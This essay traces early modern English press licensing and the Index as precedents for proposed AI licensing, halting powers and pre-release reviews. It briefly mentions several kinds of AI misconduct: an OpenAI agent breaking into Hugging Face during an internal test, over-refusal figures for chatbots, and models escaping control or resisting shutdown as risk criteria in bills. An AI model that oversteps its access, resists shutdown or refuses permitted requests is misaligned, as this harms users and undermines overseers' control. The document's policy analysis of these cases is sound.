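# Early modern press licensing as a precedent for licensing AI models

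## How early modern states licensed printing

Under press licensing, nobody could lawfully print a book until an authority had permitted it. English governments enforced this rule, with interruptions, from 1538 to 1695, and for much of that time they also limited who could own a press. The Catholic Church controlled books through a list of forbidden titles called the Index. Both systems ended long ago, but supporters and opponents of AI licensing now cite the history of the press when they debate proposals to license the companies that build advanced AI, examine models before release, or restrict who may hold a copy of one.

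Under a licensing system, whether for books or AI models, an activity or publication is unlawful unless an authority has permitted it beforehand. A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download; other developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests to them. Training and running a model both take computation, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time, and its maker is a frontier developer.

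### A manuscript's path under the Act of 1662

The English rules are easiest to follow in the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, usually called the Licensing Act. Suppose an author in London had just finished a book on medicine.

The manuscript went to a licenser, an official who read it and allowed or refused its printing. The book's subject determined which licenser read it. Law books went to the Lord Chancellor or the senior judges, books on English history and affairs of state to a Secretary of State, and heraldry to the Earl Marshal. Everything else, including medicine, went to the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London, except that the heads of the two universities licensed what their own presses printed. All of them could appoint deputies to do the reading. The licence had to cover the whole book, including the preface, tables and dedication. For a book in English, the licenser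 could demand two written copies and keep one, so that he could detect changes made after approval. If he approved the book, he signed a statement that it contained nothing contrary to the Christian faith, the doctrine of the Church of England, the government or good morals. The printer had to print that licence, with the licenser's name, at the front of the book. The Act set no deadline for the licenser's decision and did not allow a refused author to appeal.

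The book also needed an entry in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. The entry recorded who owned the sole right to print the title. Anyone who printed or sold a registered book without the owner's consent forfeited the copies and owed six shillings and eightpence for each, half to the king and half to the owner if he sued within six months.

The Act also limited who could print. It let the number of master printers fall, by death or otherwise, to twenty, not counting the king's printers and those of the universities. The Archbishop and the Bishop of London filled any vacancy. Each printer gave a £300 bond that he would print only licensed books, and he had to put his name on whatever he printed. He could keep two presses, or three if he had been a senior officer of the Company. Carpenters and smiths could not make a press, or parts for one,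 without first telling the Company who had ordered it. John Streater, a London stationer, obtained a section that exempted him from the entire Act.

Enforcement relied on searches. Royal messengers with a warrant, or the Company's officers accompanied by a constable, could enter printing houses, bookshops and binderies at any hour, ask to see the licence for work in progress, seize unlicensed sheets and arrest the people producing them. A justice of the peace then held the offenders in prison until trial. The houses of peers, and of people outside the book trades, could be searched only with a special warrant from the king or a Secretary of State. A first conviction barred a printer from his trade for three years and a second barred him for life, and judges could add fines, prison or corporal punishment short of death or maiming.

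Nipps (2014), in *Cum privilegio*, a short study of how the Act worked in practice, finds that far more than twenty presses, perhaps three times as many, were at work in the years just after 1662, and that more unregistered titles than registered ones reached the market. Her figure for presses is rough, but Goff, in *Early English Newspapers and the Law*, likewise judges that the government did not enforce the Act strictly. Still, officers arrested the bookseller Samuel Speed in December 1662 for selling law books, and after the king made the royalist pamphleteer Roger L'Estrange a licenser in August 1663, L'Estrange received dozens of warrants to make arrests. Printers therefore faced a real but uneven risk of arrest.

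### What each measure added, 1557 to 1695

Little in the Act of 1662 was new. In November 1538, Henry VIII had ordered that his Privy Council or its deputies examine and license all books before printing. *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538* (Deazley, 2008) treats this proclamation as the precedent for licensing in England.

In 1557 Queen Mary granted a royal charter to the Stationers, a London guild since 1403. The charter made them a legal corporation and reserved printing for sale to their members and to holders of royal grants. The Company then required its members to get permission from its wardens for each title and enter it in the register. This permission was also called a licence, but it determined who could print a book and did not depend on a state or church official having read it.

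Historians disagree about what Mary wanted from the charter. Its preamble complains of seditious and heretical books, and some historians conclude that the Crown granted the guild a monopoly solely to have it police the press. Deazley (2008) doubts this in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*. The guild had been asking for a charter since at least 1542, and in 1559 the Protestant Elizabeth I confirmed it in almost the same words, including its praise of Catholic doctrine, which would be odd if its main use had been to suppress Protestant books. Elizabeth also gave a church commission the task of licensing that year, but only about fifty of the roughly 1,600 titles in the register between 1557 and 1571 carry an official licence. Her government dealt with most offending books one at a time, by proclamation, or punished their makers under treason statutes.

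In 1586 a decree from the Star Chamber, a court that answered to the monarch, brought printing equipment under control. Everyone with a press had to register it with the Company, and nobody could set one up outside London except in Oxford and Cambridge. Presses less than six months old had to stand idle until the number of printers fell to a level that the Archbishop and the Bishop of London thought right. These two bishops also became the licensers for all books, and the Company's searchers could now have illegal presses sawn up or melted. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*, adds that breaking the Company's internal rules became an offence that the state would punish. The decree seems to have increased licensing. In 1585 some 13 percent of register entries named an official licenser, against 42 percent for the 1580s as a whole, which suggests a steep rise in the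 second half of the decade.

In July 1637 the Star Chamber issued a much longer code. Its 33 articles (in Rushworth, *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*) divided licensing by subject, made entry in the register compulsory, and required a fresh licence for every reprint. The decree named twenty master printers and four type-founders and allowed no more. Imported books had to land in London for inspection. Anyone who worked an unauthorised press could expect the pillory and a whipping through the city. *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1637* (Deazley, 2008) describes this as the high point of the Company's power over the trade.

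That power lasted four years. In July 1641 Parliament, by then in open conflict with Charles I, abolished the Star Chamber and the church's High Commission, which left no court to enforce the decree. Journeymen opened their own shops, printers copied one another's titles, and entries in the register declined. The first of a new run of newsbooks appeared in November 1641, and competitors followed within weeks.

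Parliament soon wanted licensing back, and so did the Stationers, who petitioned for it in April 1643. The Licensing Order of 14 June 1643 restored the licenser and the register and put them under Parliament's control. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643*, follows the historian Fredrick Siebert in arguing that this completed the transfer of press control from the Crown to Parliament. The House of Commons named its own licensers by subject, and the list in British History Online's *June 1643* (1911) has twelve names for divinity alone. John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* (1644), the best-known attack on licensing in English, against this order and published it without a licence. Oliver Cromwell went further in 1655 and suppressed all newsbooks except those that he or his council licensed, which left two titles.

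When the monarchy returned in 1660, the measures Parliament had passed without the king lost their force. The 1662 Act revived the decree of 1637 as a statute, with softer punishments. It also allowed a press at York and no longer required a new licence for an unchanged reprint. Royal messengers joined the Company's officers as searchers, which reduced the guild's part in policing. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley 2008) also lists the rules on type-founders among those that Parliament dropped, but that cannot be quite right, since section 10 of the Act keeps the number of type-founders at four.

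The Act also had an end date, two years from June 1662, so Parliament had to renew it. It did so in 1664 and 1665, and then let the Act lapse in 1679, during a political crisis over the succession. For the next six years the Crown fell back on prosecuting authors and publishers for seditious libel, the crime of criticising the monarch or the government in writing. Parliament revived the Act for seven years in 1685 and renewed it in 1693, and it expired for good in May 1695, after the Commons had refused a further renewal for reasons that were mostly commercial. (Nipps gives 1692 as the end, which is when the seven years ran out; Goff and Deazley both have 1695.)

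### The Index

Catholic Europe offers a second model. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index of prohibited books in 1559, and a revised version with general rules followed in 1564, after the Council of Trent. The Index named books and authors that Catholics were not to print, sell or read. Its rules also covered the approval of new books and expurgation, the removal of condemned passages so that a book could circulate. While England had one government, one capital and one guild to work with, the Church claimed authority over readers in many states and depended on local bishops, inquisitors and princes to enforce its decisions. A book could therefore be unavailable in one territory and openly sold in another. The Church kept the Index until 1966.

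### What licensing was for

English licensing served several aims at once, and people who cite it as a precedent often have only one of them in mind.

Religious conformity is the most visible purpose of licensing. Bishops or their deputies read most kinds of books, and the licenser's statement began with the Christian faith and the doctrine of the Church of England. The decree of 1586 followed some fifteen years of printed attacks on Elizabeth's church by both Puritans and Catholics. She issued seven of her eleven proclamations against offending books between 1570 and 1583.

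Political security mattered at least as much to the Stuart kings. While the 1662 bill was in committee, the Secretary of State told the Commons that Charles II considered it second only to the bill on the armed forces for keeping the peace. The king blamed the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" for much of the civil war. He assented to the bill nine days after the Commons ordered the committee to hurry.

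Other provisions protected the book trade. The stated purposes of the ban on importing English-language books were to keep out seditious pamphlets and to encourage printing in England. Limits on apprentices and on who could sell books reduced competition, and the Stationers had an interest in all these provisions. The register and the royal grants separately established who owned a title, which could matter greatly to a bookseller who did not care what the book said about religion.

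Harvey argues that most of the state's direct regulation of the early printing press was about trade, and that historians have overstated the control of content. This fits the decrees of 1586 and 1637 fairly well, since the Stationers' Company lobbied for both. It fits the 1662 Act less well, because the king himself pressed for it on grounds of security, and L'Estrange, who did much of the enforcement, thought the Stationers too unreliable to regulate the press.

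The aims are hard to separate because a single rule could serve two of them. The Stationers told the Privy Council in 1586 that heresy and treason would spread if every man could print, and that the danger would disappear "if onlie knowne men doo prynte". The 1662 Act obliged master printers to give work to any unemployed journeyman who asked for it. The reason given in the Act is that men without work had been doing much of the secret printing, though the rule also looks like a welfare measure for the guild.

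The Act had mixed success in protecting owners of copies and often failed to suppress sedition. The widow Ann Seyle, whose husband had bought the rights to Peter Heylin's *Cosmography*, reissued the book for more than a decade without a competitor. Samuel Butler obtained a royal prohibition against anyone else printing the second part of his poem *Hudibras*, but pirated editions kept appearing. Nipps lists many seditious pamphlets that were published despite the censors' attempts to stop them.

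## What licensing AI models would involve

The Act of 1662 controlled who could own a press, what could be printed, and what officers could do about a book already on sale. Proposals for AI separate these powers, and people call most of these proposals "licensing". A law could require a company to get a licence before it trains a frontier model. It could let any company train one but require approval before the company offers it to users. It could restrict only the release of model weights. It could let companies release any model but give an official or a judge the power to halt one that proves dangerous. Or the government could ask developers to submit models for voluntary testing before release.

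These five instruments differ most when the authority does nothing. An author in 1662 whose licenser never replied could not lawfully print, and a company that needed a licence to train or release a model would usually be in the same position. If the government only has a power to halt, the model stays in use until the government acts. Under a voluntary review, the developer can release the model even if the government objects. Most measures now being debated in Washington are powers to halt or voluntary reviews, so they are not licensing in the sense once applied to books.

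### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Altman also asked for independent audits and wanted the rules to spare smaller companies and open-source projects.

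Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described what such licences might look like in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and AI developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily all agree with every claim in the paper. They argued that frontier models needed their own rules because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, users find ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft.

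Anderljung and colleagues described two licences that would apply before a company broke a rule, whereas a regulator with ordinary powers punishes the company afterwards. To get a deployment licence, a developer would have to show that a finished model met safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Those standards would include a risk assessment, tests by outside experts and monitoring after release. Depending on the results, the developer might release the model freely, with added safeguards, or not at all.

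A company would need a development licence before training a model. The regulator would look mainly at the company, including whether it could protect its weights from theft, kept a register of safety incidents, and assessed the risks of a training run before starting one. The proposal gives two reasons for control this early. Someone can steal a model before its release, and companies use models internally, and test them on hired workers, long before launch. The proposal also cites US laws that already treat some research this way. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

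The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" did not recommend licensing the models of that year. It argued that licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. It warned that premature rules could become fixed while the technology was still poorly understood, that heavy rules could slow safety research, and that a regulator with too little expertise might end up serving the industry. Because regulation can also entrench established companies, the paper suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

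The evidence of possible harm has grown since 2023, when the authors judged that deployed models did not yet appear able to pose severe risks to public safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the breach began in one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved an unreleased model. This supports the authors' case for regulating development as well as deployment. Their other condition, that milder regulation looks inadequate, is still unmet because Congress has not yet tried any.

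### A licence to develop

The National AI Charter Act comes closest to a licence to develop. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, released it as a framework on 1 October 2026 and modelled it on the oversight of national banks. According to *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, while smaller ones would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need fresh approval after ten years.

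The conditions concern the company more than any particular model. Its board would have to include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. It could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, and it could not run a search engine or a social network. A company without a charter could not do business in AI. The charter requirement resembles the old limit on master printers, although Jayapal sets no maximum number of companies. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which firms would have to apply.

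The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would go further and temporarily stop development. According to The Standard, the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and impose a pause until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a system whose training used 10²⁵ FLOP or more, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Developers would have no way to ask for an exception. The department's later rules might amount to licensing, but superintelligence itself would stay banned, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

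The reach of the permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. The Standard describes it as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists more specific criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Accelerating research is a much lower bar than surpassing people in most fields. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban could cover far more than its title suggests.

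### Approval to deploy

The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, examine AI models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Under the procedure MeriTalk describes, a developer would give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

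The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Act of 1662, by contrast, set the licenser no deadline. A deadline limits the harm that a slow or understaffed reviewer can do to a company, but an overloaded agency could let a dangerous model through by default. Each substantial modification would require a new review, so a company that updates its models often could face several a year.

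Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. In *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* (New Jersey 101.5), he says the bill is meant to make sure AI can be deployed safely and denies that it is about "stopping AI or stifling innovation".

Earlier bills had proposed other forms of approval. *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (AGORA, 2024) summarises a proposal to create a federal office that would evaluate models for national security risks, and to ban the deployment of risky ones. That bill lapsed. In 2025 senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to congress.wiki's copy of the text, the bill would bar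 anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with the programme, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A developer complies by taking part and handing over what the department asks for. The ban therefore seems to punish a refusal to be tested, and leaves open what should happen to a model that does badly.

### Restrictions on releasing weights

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can add safeguards later or switch the model off. The developer loses that control once other people have the weights. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

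Some people want a separate rule for releasing model weights. In 2023, Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, called for a licensing regime under which developers could not freely share models above a certain size and capability. Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious. They valued open release because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account, but they suggested delaying it for frontier models until developers could show that deployment was safe, as security researchers delay publishing a software flaw until the maker has fixed it.

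No major bill now before Congress deals with weights alone. S. 2938 counts open-source release as deployment, according to *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* (Biometric Update), so a developer would have to submit to federal testing before publishing weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that mainly creates a power to halt, releasing weights could count as a "substantial modification" of a model. The developer would then have to publish a new report on the model's risks but would not need anyone's consent.

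Export controls are another route. A company must apply to the Commerce Department before sending certain goods or technology abroad, and a refusal blocks the transfer but doesn't affect domestic use. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Commerce had demanded export licences for them. If Mills is right, that was the first direct use of export controls on model weights.

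### A power to halt a model

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would license the inspectors of AI developers rather than the developers themselves. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and give the largest of them the most duties. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if, for example, one lost its independence from the industry.

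The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed to the incident in one of several ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

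The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, including its training and the company's internal use of it. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary must make a new finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the government must justify the order, and can then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

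An order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would not clearly bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone, so the power looks much stronger over models that a company runs itself.

The AI Kill Switch Act relies on the Department of Homeland Security instead. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, and they would have 15 days to report a serious incident. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, Homeland Security could order the developer to slow the system down or switch it off. A developer that ignored an emergency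 order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill is a poor fit for the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast notes that it covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this requirement would exclude a new model in its first months on sale, when its developer knows least about how people will use it.

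Anthropic has drafted a bill that would give the government a narrower power. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA) relays a Politico report, dated 16 October 2026, that company representatives had shown the draft to members of Congress. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would report such risks to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it.

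The harm thresholds in Anthropic's draft match those of the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires the government to persuade a judge first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Involving a judge protects a developer against a hasty or political order, but delays action in the kind of emergency for which both measures exist.

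The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model where necessary, even if disaster is not imminent. This power comes from the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which defines general-purpose models as those that can do many different tasks. Developers do not need permission to release a model, but they must notify the Commission when its training compute reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the law presumes a "systemic risk". They must also test such a model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

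### Voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

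The order does not penalise developers that decline review, and it gives no official the power to refuse a release. Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A company might still take part to get help with security, or to avoid giving Congress a reason to make reviews compulsory.

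The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 involves the government even less. Trump signed it with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord has no legal force, so a company that breaks its promise risks its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill.

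### Where the measures stand

At the start of December 2026, none of the American bills had become law.

| Measure | Instrument | Who decides | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act | Licence to develop, plus approval to deploy and a power to halt | Congress or a new authority | Framework only; no bill yet |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | Ban on development, at least until a new department makes rules | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | In House and Senate committees |
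| American AI Security Act | Approval to deploy | NSA | In House committees since November |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Power to halt | Secretary of Commerce, with court review | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Power to halt | Department of Homeland Security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Power to halt | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Still a draft when Politico reported it in October |
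| EU AI Act | Power to halt | European Commission | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary pre-release review | Developers choose whether to take part | In force |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment, with no government review | The companies | In effect; no legal force |

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post in November, wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before then. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported ten days later that the full text had not appeared. Unlike the original, the revised bill would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte has not agreed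 to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those margins fall well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so any of these bills would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) quotes a September post in which he objected that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry.

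## How the comparison is drawn

The printing press was part of the debate over AI licences from the start. In his Senate testimony of May 2023, Altman asked for a licensing agency and also compared AI to Gutenberg's invention, speaking of a "printing press moment", a time of large benefits and upheavals. The economist Bruce Yandle then pointed out, in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, that Elizabeth I had controlled printers in something like the way Altman wanted to control AI companies. Most writers who have since taken up the comparison oppose licensing, but they disagree about what governments did to the press, and some are arguing about something other than licences.

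### Who cites the press, and for what

Yandle asks who profits from licensing. According to his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, a regulation lasts when one group supports it on moral grounds and another makes money from it. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales, and a ban gave bootleggers a day without legal competitors. He suspects that Altman may be both Baptist and bootlegger. Yandle writes that Elizabeth gave transferable printing rights to a member of the printers' guild. That describes the royal grants of exclusive rights to certain books better than the bishops' reading of manuscripts. His parallel can support a warning about protected markets, but it has little bearing on whether an official can usefully examine a product before release.

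In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) presents the press as the first example of a recurring pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church hailed printing as a "divine art" until Protestants used it to spread their ideas, and the Crown used the press for its own proclamations before it licensed other people's books. Dickinson's later examples include novels, an 1899 newspaper article that warned of "brain-rot" from magazines, and the comic books that a US Senate subcommittee investigated in 1954. He concludes that legislators should usually rely on existing general law to govern new technology.

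Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) replies directly to Anderljung and colleagues. It draws on the Enlightenment more than on the Stationers. Howard argues that most earlier societies kept dangerous tools such as education and political power for an elite, and that the Enlightenment replaced this with trust in people at large. He thinks licensing would undo that, because a few companies would hold the full models while everyone else used restricted versions.

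Howard's essay also repeats a mistake about printing. He quotes the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who write that policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict earlier inventions such as the press, the phonograph and the cinema. English press licensing alone contradicts this. Dickinson's argument relies on the opposite claim, that rulers hurried to suppress the press, but all three writers recommend much the same restraint towards AI.

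The essayist Ashutosh Jogalekar uses Milton's *Areopagitica* to argue against California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have made developers of very large models adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut them down. It would not have required an official to approve a model before release, the kind of requirement Milton opposed.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, opposes AI licences without relying on the history of print. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he starts from a 1552 law that licensed English alehouses and from his own agency's three million radio licences. He calls a licence "an act of exclusion". In his experience, broadcasters kept the privilege while the industry gradually persuaded the government to drop the duties attached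 to it. Unlicensed operators also kept appearing, including one who ran a station from a laptop in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expects the same from people who use open models. He would apply the standards of behaviour that a licence imposes to everyone who offers AI, and create an agency to enforce them. Parliament could similarly have used the Act of 1662 to make every printer put his name on his books without limiting the trade to twenty masters.

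In *Understanding technology regulation through history* (2025), Ali Ekber Cinar, a doctoral candidate in law, comes closest to drawing a lesson in favour of regulation from print. He studied English responses to the press from the 1470s to the early 1700s. In McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), he explains that people needed money and a direct connection to the technology to influence the rules, and that preventing monopoly and censorship depended on involving many different groups. He wants AI regulation to involve a similarly wide range of groups. His two findings are in tension, because the authors and readers who might have resisted a monopoly mostly lacked the money and the presses. Involving a variety of interests also did not prevent licensing in 1662, when the king, the bishops, Parliament and the Stationers all had a stake in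 the Act.

Ada Palmer, a historian of censorship, has also written about AI. In *We are an information revolution species* (2023), she argues that the dangers lie in the choices people make about a technology, not in the technology itself. She asks for safety nets and copyright reform, which press licensing never offered. In UChicago News' *Historian Ada Palmer traces censorship of radical ideas across centuries*, she describes how early modern authorities, like today's media companies, had to decide whether to control material before the public saw it or release it and act later if it turned out to be bad. She treats this as a serious choice for each society and does not claim that the history of the press has settled it.

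Jacob Mchangama is more hostile to control. Dickinson takes much of his account of early printing from Mchangama's history of free speech, so the two are not independent sources. Mchangama sees "elite panic" whenever a new medium gives ordinary people direct access to information. In *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, he criticises attempts to block speech before anyone has created it. In 2024, his organisation tried 268 prompts on controversial but legal subjects, and chatbots refused more than 40 percent of them; a year later they refused about a quarter. Mchangama also describes a Senate hearing at which Marsha Blackburn told a Google executive to shut down a model that had invented defamatory stories about her. Google disabled consumer access to it the next day. These cases closely resemble book censorship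 but are less relevant to testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

Some commentators think the United States already licenses models in practice. Lee (2026) makes the claim in his title, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and the headline *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* borrows a term from press law. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* cites a report that the Commerce Secretary warned Altman in June 2026 not to release GPT-5.6 without prior approval. OpenAI began with a limited preview at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress cites a report of 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. If a company dares not refuse such a request, the effect is close to that of a licence, whatever Executive Order 14409 says. The arrangement is less explicit than the Act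 of 1662, which named the licensers and specified what they should look for.

### Press, book, printer or author

Few of these writers say which part of AI corresponds to the press. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI governance, observes that each analogy for AI leads to a different kind of regulation. This is true even within the print analogy, because a model has something in common with a press, a book, a printer and an author.

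*The New Landlords* (Wilcox, 2026) describes a powerful model that a Beijing laboratory released in July, promising to make its weights free to download later that month. A hospital could then run it without sending patient records outside, and a government ministry could run it without asking anyone's permission. Such releases divide opinion in the United States. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, backed open weights in a public letter, while some officials distrust them, partly because the best ones are Chinese. A legislature might have to decide whether a release like this should need a licence.

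Some opponents of licensing compare releasing an AI model to giving a printing press to anyone who wants one. FIRE argues that the US government cannot regulate the press any more than it can regulate the words printed on it, and that AI deserves the same protection. Howard similarly calls a model a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, which nobody can make incapable of misuse. On this view, the legislature should allow the release and punish people who use the model unlawfully. However, a press adds nothing to the text that a printer sets, whereas a model can give its user instructions he did not have. The maker of the model therefore seems to bear some responsibility that the maker of a press would not. An Elizabethan official would also have taken the comparison as a reason to regulate models, since officials then required presses to be registered and had illegal ones sawn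 up.

If a model's weights are like a book, releasing them is publication, and requiring a licence to do so is the sort of rule that Milton attacked. *When Gatekeepers Panic* compares open models with the *Encyclopédie*, the eighteenth-century French reference work, and argues that its censors objected to the wrong people being able to read it without a mediator, and rarely called the information false. The comparison with books also provides a good argument for control before release. Dickinson explains that English governments turned to licensing partly because countless copies of a pamphlet could circulate before officers caught its author. Weights spread faster than pamphlets, and deleting one copy leaves the others untouched. However, a licenser could read a whole book, whereas nobody can learn what a model will do by reading its weights.

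A model that a company runs on its own machines is more like a printer, who turns out pages to customers' orders. The Act of 1662 put many of its duties on the master printer. Newman, in *The AI Attenuation Problem*, notes that the first exclusive printing right in England also went to a printer, not an author. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would similarly place duties on large AI developers instead of on particular models or uses. For an open-weight release, this means setting conditions on the laboratory while it still has the only copy. After the release, everyone who downloads the model is like a printer who has given no bond, and many will be hard to find. American law could also reach a laboratory in Beijing only indirectly.

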